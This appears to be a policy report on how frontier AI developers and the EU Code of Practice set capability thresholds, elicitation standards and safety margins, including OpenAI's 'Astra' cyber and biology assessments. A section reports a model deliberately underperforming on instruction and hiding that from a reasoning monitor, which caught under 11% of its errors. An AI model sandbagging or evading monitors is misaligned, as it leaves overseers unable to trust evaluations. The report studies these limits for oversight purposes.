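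The blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, on the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, was more critical. It noted that OpenAI's claim of safety depended for the first time on its safeguards, rather than just on the model's limited abilities. It also objected that OpenAI's security standard was vague, that the company had not said whether it met the standard, and that outsiders could not have checked such a claim. OpenAI says it published only a summary of its safeguards because the full report could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but it doesn't explain why the company could not say whether it met its own standard.

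When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it again treated the model as High in biology and described it as on the cusp. This time it did so mainly to prepare the organisation for updates that might make the model more capable. The precaution therefore covered expected gains in capability as well as doubt about the current model, so it was closer to the kind of margin Anthropic and Google DeepMind originally planned.

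### How refusals and expert baselines change a result

By 2026, several biology scores had passed their indicative thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High threshold. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
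|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment acts as a kind of safety margin, and it put Astra over the threshold on the tacit knowledge test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. SecureBio's less generous method leaves out refused questions, so the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the threshold. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI tested a version of Astra with fewer restrictions. Using such a version here too would have shown how many of the refused questions Astra could answer.

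The choice of expert baseline also affects whether a test indicates High capability. For three of the tests, OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For tacit knowledge, it used the experts' most common answers, which raised the threshold from 63% to 80%. Every model in the ChatGPT agent comparison scored above 63%, so with the lower baseline this test would have indicated High in July 2025.

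OpenAI decided that Astra was High in biology but not Critical. The model did not reach any of the four indicative thresholds for Critical. In one test, its predictions of which altered viral shells would package successfully had a correlation of 0.528 with laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI called several of these thresholds preliminary and difficult to set, but it did not take that uncertainty as a reason to treat Astra as Critical. One argument for that decision is that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529, so Astra was no closer to the threshold on this test.

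OpenAI also judged Astra to be below High in self-improvement. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's research, which was below the indicative threshold. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points in either direction. The framework has no standard for deciding whether that is enough doubt to apply the "cannot rule out" rule, so this is a matter of judgement.

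### Astra and the Critical threshold for cyberattacks

In early August 2026, before Astra's release, internal tests showed large advances in its hacking ability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI restricted the model's network and tool access, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring all of its work as an agent. The company also paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

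*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework's wording is stronger and calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It reported on 18 August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, but that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident.

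Whether this satisfied the framework depends on when OpenAI specified a Critical standard. If the new security requirements counted as one, work that met them could continue. But the 2025 framework contained no such standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI still described that update as future work, so outsiders had no published standard against which to check its decision to continue.

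The case also shows a limit of the "cannot rule out" rule for Critical models, which need safeguards during development. If a company applies the rule only when test results arrive, the model may already have been in use inside the company for some time. OpenAI had tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, but it did not require monitoring of all Astra's tool use until 7 August. An alert threshold set well below Critical could have triggered that requirement earlier. The framework also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so if the company had made such a forecast, it could have acted earlier under its existing rules.

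On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated this score, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then succeeded with a different one that it recalled. The company therefore built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

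Experts at OpenAI also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. It broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some standard defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

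Tests by the security company Irregular were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A model is rated Critical if it meets either of two conditions. One requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts described attacks on only two. The other requires that the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal, and sets no minimum number. Irregular's results left some room to argue for a lower rating, but OpenAI chose the more cautious one.

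### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The release was consistent with the framework if the safeguards were good enough, because even a confirmed Critical rating does not forbid release.

As part of its case for those safeguards, OpenAI cited Astra's refusal of 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some prompts still got past the model, OpenAI also relied on filters, account bans and real-time monitoring for unauthorised actions. Four outside companies searched for jailbreaks that defeated the whole system while leaving the model able to do the dangerous task, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it then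 addressed.

OpenAI also limited who could use the strongest hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would have access at first. This reduces the damage if OpenAI has underestimated the model, but the company admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate work on security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, while the version for approved defenders completed 92%. OpenAI said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and that it would expand access for defenders in stages.

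Alongside the release, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It had paused the run for weeks and decided to resume based on its own assessment.

The framework also permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

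### When the models could browse

In February 2025, OpenAI tested deep research, its model for web research, with and without browsing. On hacking challenges, the model sometimes found published solutions online, but some cases were harder to classify. For example, a page with part of a solution could help the model, but a solution to a different challenge was legitimate background.

To account for this, the testers also calculated a generous score that included the contaminated attempts, and even that score was below the High threshold. Copied answers can only raise a score, so when the generous score is too low, testers can rule out the threshold without identifying every copied answer. When the generous score is above the threshold, this method can't show whether the model would have reached it without copying.

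For GPT-5, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, which it does not name, during the ProtocolQA runs with browsing. It also used a classifier to flag possible cheating and had people review every flagged run. Removing leaks can change a score noticeably. OpenAI originally reported that an unrestricted version of o3 with browsing scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert's 42%, but after further decontamination it lowered the figure to below the expert's score.

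Web access helped on some tests and made no difference on others:

| Model and test | Web access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, tacit knowledge | With and without browsing | Some gain from browsing |
| ChatGPT agent, reproducing AI research papers | With and without browsing | No gain, although the papers' code was online |
| ChatGPT agent, hacking challenges | None | Similar to o3 |
| Astra, predicting which viral shells package successfully | Web search | Below the indicative threshold for Critical |
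| Astra, OpenAI's expert-led attacks | Web access | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system |
| Astra, Irregular's tests | No public internet | No success against fully hardened targets |
| Astra, ExploitGym | Offline | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The gain on the tacit knowledge questions is the most informative. OpenAI had never published them, so the model could not have copied the answers, which suggests that browsing supplied useful knowledge. The contrast between OpenAI's and Irregular's attacks on hardened targets is weaker evidence, because the targets differed and OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents.

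After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a version of ExploitGym that stays offline and does not let agents install software during a run. For the most dangerous tests, the company accepted a less complete measure of what an attacker could do. The expert-led attacks partly made up for this because they used a few long runs with web access, which people could watch more closely than thousands of automated runs.

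### When a model can hide its abilities

OpenAI can rule out that a model has reached a threshold only if a low score means the model lacks the ability. To check this assumption, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret.

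Astra underperformed in these tests because it was instructed to. When OpenAI told it that its reasoning was monitored but did not ask it to avoid detection, the monitor caught about as many of the deliberate errors as it did without that warning. But in a separate test, where Astra was instructed to attack a planted target, a similar warning alone made it reveal less in its written reasoning. OpenAI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, which makes underperformance without instructions less likely but does not restore the monitor's ability to detect it. This uncertainty matters most where low scores kept Astra below a threshold, as they did for Critical in biology and High in self-improvement.

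For models that may underperform on purpose, the Preparedness Framework recommends either elicitation that overcomes the behaviour or a conservative upper bound on the score. A model that hides its ability can give a wrong answer instead of refusing, so counting refusals as correct does not give an upper bound. Further training on good solutions would be a more direct check, since it often recovered the hidden abilities of password-locked models.

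## The European Union's code of practice and other companies' policies

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The chapter lists the uncertainties the margin must cover but does not give a number for its size.

### Who signs the code and who enforces it

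The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are frontier models that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Their providers must assess and reduce those risks, and the EU's code of practice offers one way to do so. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission released it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers only models with systemic risk.

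Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that decline lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that these companies must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still comply with the Act, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the code also informs how the Commission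 assesses the alternatives that non-signatories choose. Meta may therefore have to explain why its precautions are as good as a margin that meets the code.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. It can also order a company to take a model off the market, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

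Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which could become the first real test of its powers. The legal duty comes from the Act, so too small a safety margin would matter mainly as evidence that a company had not properly assessed or reduced the risk.

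### What the margin has to cover

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory defines "systemic risk tiers", which serve as its capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable after including a safety margin.

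The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- **The sources of the risk.** The chapter's example is an improvement in the model's capabilities after the assessment.
- **The assessment.** The examples are under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments.
- **The safeguards.** People may get around them, switch them off or subvert them.

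Samwald and colleagues thus include every term of the sum for test points. Growth and users' later gains fall under the sources of risk, and the tester's shortfall falls under the assessment. Later improvements and under-elicitation appear only as examples, so a company might argue that it does not have to allow for both. That would be hard to defend for a frontier model, since both have repeatedly changed test results.

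That sum leaves out safeguards because it measures only a model's distance from a capability threshold. The code's margin applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, so it still matters once a model has crossed a tier. Suppose filters stop 99.9% of 10,000 dangerous requests a year, letting 10 through. If the company considers 20 acceptable, it seems to have a twofold margin. But a jailbreak that lowered the filters' success rate to 99% would let 100 through.

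The reference to past accuracy offers a practical way to choose a margin. In an invented example, better elicitation raised the scores of a company's last four models by 4, 7, 9 and 12 points after their assessments. An allowance of 6 points would have been too small for three of them. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, but using them would be better than guessing.

The code also requires new assessments, so the margin doesn't have to cover every later gain. A company must update its Model Report, the safety report it gives the AI Office, if new tools, further training or more computing time materially change what a model can do. If the company makes such a change itself, it must complete a full assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities have not changed.

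Under these rules, the margin mainly has to cover capability growth between tests during development and gains from better techniques that users discover. To help find those gains before attackers do, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code's Safety and Security chapter also requires a "sufficiently wide" margin when a company treats a new model as no more dangerous than an older one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company can then skip some requirements, including external evaluation. The chapter does not clearly rule out using each new model as the reference for the next, in which case several minor increases could add up to a large one.

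### The conditions of a test

The appendix on elicitation requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose. The chapter suggests adjusting computing time, rate limits, scaffolds, tools and prompts, and training the model further. It also sets two minimum conditions.

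One requirement in the code is that testers be as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. The company chooses those people when it writes its risk scenarios, so it could make the test easier to pass by choosing less capable ones. The code is more specific about computer security, where it defines non-government attackers as a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A similar description of the people likely to misuse a model would let the AI Office compare the testers' effort with a fixed standard.

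Testers must also match the model's expected use, including its tools and scaffolds. Expected use covers products the company is planning or considering. It also covers known uses of similar models, unless the company can rule out its own model being used that way. If rival models can search the web, a developer generally cannot justify a closed-book test on the grounds that its own product has no search tool yet.

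The appendix does not name web access, manuals or worked examples. Web access clearly counts as a tool. It is less clear whether documents do, although users can paste a manual into any model's prompt. A company could argue that it had matched the expected tools and scaffolds without supplying any documents. The general duty to minimise under-elicitation is a strong argument against this, since a manual can raise a score by tens of points. The chapter also suggests that testers record how the test differs from real use, which would include a blocked internet connection.

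Companies must give testers enough time for the particular risk and method. The chapter sets no fixed minimum, but it gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most cases. That is four weeks, or about five rounds of improvement in the hypothetical schedule for government testers. The same standard applies to external evaluators.

The appendix's elicitation rules also do not cover the "lighter-touch" evaluations that companies run during development at trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute. If one of these evaluations misses an ability, a full assessment would probably find it before release, but by then the company might have been using the model internally for months.

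### Following one threshold through METR's sample framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might put the code into practice. METR based it mainly on the safety chapter but does not promise that it fully complies. For cyberattacks, a company using the framework would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It sets a tier. A model reaches the tier if, when fully elicited, it solves hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours, with 50% reliability.
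2. It plans safeguards. Before developing such a model, it secures the weights against most thieves. Before release, it arranges to verify the identity of anyone who wants advanced hacking abilities, monitor for crime and filter harmful requests.
3. It estimates when its models will reach the tier, with a range of dates.
4. During development, it runs lighter tests, for example each time effective compute doubles and before it gives the model new tools.
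5. Before release, it runs the full tests and has outside evaluators run their own. Its testers train the model to use tools and try several scaffolds. They let agents work until performance levels off or the computing costs as much as paying a skilled person for the same task.
6. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, including a safety margin. If it could not find a qualified outside evaluator, it widens the margin.

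The rule for computing time is more concrete than the code's call for "adequate compute budgets". At the rate in Anthropic's 2023 policy, an attempt at an eight-hour task could cost about $1,000. But METR gives no number for the margin, so a company would still have to work one out.

A safety margin could be stated in hours of expert work. Suppose the capability threshold is set at tasks that take an expert eight hours. Suppose also, with invented factors, that the length of task a model can handle doubles between tests, that better elicitation would multiply it by 1.25, and that users will later multiply it by 1.6. A company that allowed for all three would divide eight hours by 2 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 4 and set its alert threshold at two-hour tasks. A company that allowed only for growth between tests would set its alert threshold at four-hour tasks. A model that could handle three-hour tasks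 would trigger the first company's alert but not the second's, although both companies could call their margins appropriate.

A model that solves eight-hour challenges only 20% of the time is below the tier, but it could still be dangerous if an attacker can retry. The tier is also out of date. GPT-6 Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and an operating system suggest that the strongest models are well above it, and the code would require their developers to define a higher tier.

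For biological and chemical weapons, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs like Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless later evidence such as a laboratory trial shows otherwise. The developers of these models had added safeguards as a precaution, so the tier already includes some caution. METR also suggests identity checks if material in a user's prompt could substantially increase a model's chemical or biological abilities. Testers would need to run an open-book test to find out whether it could.

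### Checking a margin that has no number

The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose, so a regulator cannot tell from the definition whether a 5-point margin is enough. But signatories must tell the AI Office the details of their margins, the conditions under which their justification would fail, and how they elicited the model. They must also provide at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request.

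With this information, the AI Office can check whether a company considered each kind of uncertainty. It can also run its own tests of the model. Suppose a company reports a score of 50% and a tier that starts at 70%, which leaves a margin of 20 points. If the Office gets 64% with a better scaffold, under-elicitation accounts for 14 of those points. The company would have to show that the remaining 6 were enough to cover the other kinds of uncertainty.

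This check works only if the company states its margin in the same unit as its tier. The chapter lets companies estimate risk in words such as "moderate", and a company could also give the "details" of its margin as a paragraph of reasoning. The AI Office could ask for a separate figure for each uncertainty, with the evidence behind it, without prescribing their size. Martino Lena similarly proposes a public classification for companies' safety decisions in general, which would make their choices visible without dictating them. She objects that the Office currently enforces standards that the providers partly define themselves.

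GovAI finds that biological evaluations differ so much in their methods, baselines and reporting formats that comparing companies is hard. It also finds that tests focus on the standard public version of a model and less consistently cover versions for approved users, who may face fewer restrictions. A common reporting format would help the Office notice an unusually small margin, though a company might have good reasons for one, such as better tests.

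The Office also has limited staff and time. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the whole unit did nothing but test models, in teams of four that spent 20 business days on each risk, it could test about 28 models a year for the four named risks. Companies do not have to submit the Model Report until release, and may send an interim version first. The Office may therefore discover an inadequate margin only once people are using the model.

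A fixed numerical margin would be easier to enforce but could give false assurance, because ten points means something different on an easy quiz than on a realistic attack. The present wording lets the AI Office challenge a margin that is missing, unexplained or contradicted by tests, but is much less useful for deciding between two well-argued margins of different sizes. The public can judge even less, because companies only have to publish summaries, which need not describe the margin.

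### What other companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. Seven promised to elicit a model's full capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42. The table shows the nine companies whose policies the previous sections did not cover.

| Company | Promised full elicitation | Methods named in the passages METR quotes | Signed the EU code |
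|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Tools and scaffolds that an attacker might use | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Further training, better prompts, cooperating agents, tools and plugins | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | "Maximal capability evaluations", without details | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Prompts, further training and tools | Not listed |
| xAI | No | None | Safety chapter only |
| Cohere | No | None | Yes |
| NVIDIA, Naver and Magic | No | None | Not listed |

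Microsoft's promise is the most specific. Its testers will connect the model to whichever tools work best and extrapolate from their own resources to those of likely attackers. That extrapolation could serve as a safety margin, but Microsoft doesn't say how to do it. Amazon wants its tests to find the "outer bounds" of a model's critical capabilities, but if Barnett and Thiergart are right, testing can establish only a lower bound.

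Meta's policy addresses later gains more directly. Its testers consider abilities that might make further improvements to a model more likely, such as automated AI research. Meta also promises not to release a model that significantly helps with a catastrophic scenario, even if the model does not make the scenario possible. The gap between those two levels works as a safety margin, stated in words rather than numbers. But Meta may also consider an attacker's costs and other obstacles, which could lead it to judge the same model less dangerous.

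None of these elicitation passages mentions web access by name or gives a numerical margin. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the policies that METR compared, and the new versions do not specify the tools for a test either.

Several of xAI's thresholds measured behaviour instead of ability. One required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A very capable model could meet this standard by refusing to answer. By signing the safety chapter, xAI accepted a duty to elicit its models' capabilities, which its own policy did not include.

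Developers' promises to elicit capabilities are also separate from their published accounts of doing so. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared the elicitation methods that eight developers had reported for one model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described using tools, along with repeated attempts or longer reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's AI research tests, Google DeepMind reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each set totals about 32 hours, so testers could compare many short attempts with fewer long ones.

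The Institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4 or models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These companies may have used some without reporting them, but outsiders cannot tell whether a low score meant that the model lacked a capability or that the test failed to elicit it. Of the five companies, only xAI has signed the safety chapter and so promised to describe its elicitation to the AI Office.

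## Measured gains after testing, compared with the margins

Most developers' policies allow for later gains without putting a number on them. Researchers have measured how much existing models improve with better tools, further training or more computing time. The results range from no improvement to a sevenfold increase in the length of the tasks a model can complete. A safety margin has to cover only the gains beyond what the testers elicited, because the test score already includes the rest.

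### METR's experiment of March 2024

METR wanted to estimate how much a modest further effort could improve a model's performance as an agent, so that testers could choose a margin. The models are now obsolete, but the experiment separates what the developer's training added from what an outside team added afterwards.

METR collected 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, faulty servers to repair and questions to research on the web. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the total weight, and hacking only 2%. Agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point their success rates had levelled off.

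METR began with the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions. In a simple scaffold that let it run commands and Python code, the model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2). OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded on 30% (±6) in the same scaffold.

METR then improved the scaffold in three stages. It adopted OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. Finally, it had the agent propose eight actions at every step and had a second copy of the model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose the best one. This agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks (±6).

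OpenAI's training had added 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR's best scaffold gained from using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has trained a model well to act as an agent, others cannot easily make it dramatically more capable, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. A poor scaffold could also lower the score. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

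METR lists several reasons why its estimates could be too high. It picked tasks on which it expected these agents to differ, and it kept some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on some of their tasks. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so part of the 26 points may reflect a weak starting point.

Other limits could have made the estimates too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, and OpenAI may have trained its models less on those, which would leave more room for easy gains. METR could train the model only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. METR also did not try obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

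### The margin in METR's example protocol

METR (2024) also published an example protocol for testing whether AI agents could cause serious harm without human help. It expresses a model's ability, and therefore any margin, as a length of task. Testers sort tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each later level covers tasks four times as long. Testers average the model's success rate within each level and add up the averages to get *L*. The model's time horizon in hours is then

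*H* = 4ᴸ / 60.

A model that solves everything in the lowest three levels and nothing above them has an *L* of 3 and a horizon of just over an hour. If better elicitation raised a model's success rate by 8 points on five of the seven levels, *L* would rise by 0.4 and the horizon would become about 1.7 times as long.

Testers adjust the measured horizon for what could happen after the test, such as a larger training run or several months of better elicitation, and compare the result with the capability threshold. METR does not say how large the adjustment should be. It offers only one rule, which it considers very conservative. If the measured horizon is below one hour, releasing the model, or even scaling it up fourfold, is unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Leading models have since passed one hour, so the rule no longer applies to them.

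How much the margin must cover also depends on how testers treat failures. METR's elicitation guidelines distinguish three cases:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works for almost any task. For example, a model may refuse, or describe the work instead of doing it. Testers correct these failures or count them as successes.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Testers try to overcome them on practice tasks, but leave any that remain in the final test.
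- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less may make more mistakes. Testers can either correct these failures in the final test or try to solve them beforehand on the practice tasks.

Counting easily fixable failures as successes includes some of the users' later gains in the score, so the margin does not have to cover them. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. The team would then declare that it knew of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that its margin was sufficient. Later, another team would try to beat the score, and the testers would compare their projections with what the model could actually do. METR called the guidelines informed guesses because it had not yet tried the whole procedure.

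### Gains expressed as training compute

Anthropic stated its first buffer in effective compute, so comparing it with a gain in test points requires a conversion. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes one, called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with a web browser. Researchers estimate the larger amount of compute, *C′*, that a model of the same type would need to reach that score without the browser. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

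Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' experiments and could often calculate only a minimum gain. In one experiment, a small model generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a trained checker selected the best. This system outperformed a model trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the technique was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The table shows several of these techniques.

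| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Worked examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Agent scaffold for programming | More than 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
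| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

The individual figures are unreliable. Researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique works best. A large gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark, not that the technique is powerful. Davidson and colleagues got much lower estimates for step-by-step reasoning from another set of models. They also suspect that the gain from combining techniques is smaller than the product of their separate gains. However, larger models often benefited more than small ones.

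Anthropic's first buffer was sixfold, which left a margin of 1.5-fold after fourfold growth, far below even the lower end of this range. Covering both that growth and an unused technique worth 5 to 20 times as much compute would have required a 20- to 80-fold buffer.

That comparison is fair only if the testers had left the technique out. If their own techniques gave a factor of 5 and users later reached a factor of 8, the margin would have to cover only 8/5, or 1.6. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed fell within the 1% cost limit in Anthropic's 2023 policy, so a tester who followed it would have captured most of these gains. But in the worst case, even a later 1.6-fold gain would have slightly exceeded the buffer.

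The same conversion can roughly express METR's 8 points as an increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If that tenfold increase raised scores on METR's tasks by about 26 points, and every doubling of compute adds the same number of points as the last, then 8 points correspond to 10^(8/26) times the compute, or about twice as much. A 1.5-fold increase corresponds to less than 5 points. METR's scores had an uncertainty of 6 points in either direction, so its experiment could not have shown whether an outside team's gains would fit within Anthropic's remainder.

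### Larger token budgets

Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping it too soon. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on some of their private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

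Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate in AISI's tests by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain cost more than the last. An attacker could still easily afford these budgets, since an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold.

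*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers other subjects as well. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and let them revise and resubmit their answers. In half of the attempts, the models were told whether each answer was correct. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget testers typically use and the limit in this experiment.

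| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

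The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple, so people who tailor a scaffold to the task may gain more.

On software tasks, the gain depended on the tester's starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows little further gain because testers often already give models several million tokens on these benchmarks. On HealthBench, even a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference.

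McFadyen and colleagues also analysed results from ten models on AISI's hacking challenges and found that every model was still improving at 50 million tokens. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress on its cyber ranges at 100 million tokens.

AISI suggests that computing time helps most when an agent can check its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were correct and 8.3 when they did not. A hacker often finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone growing a virus may wait days, so the gains in hacking may not carry over to biology.

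Gains from larger budgets do not always carry over to computer defence either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, reports that larger budgets raised success on the hacking benchmark Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on the defensive benchmark BOTS v1. Defensive agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had missed the crucial information.

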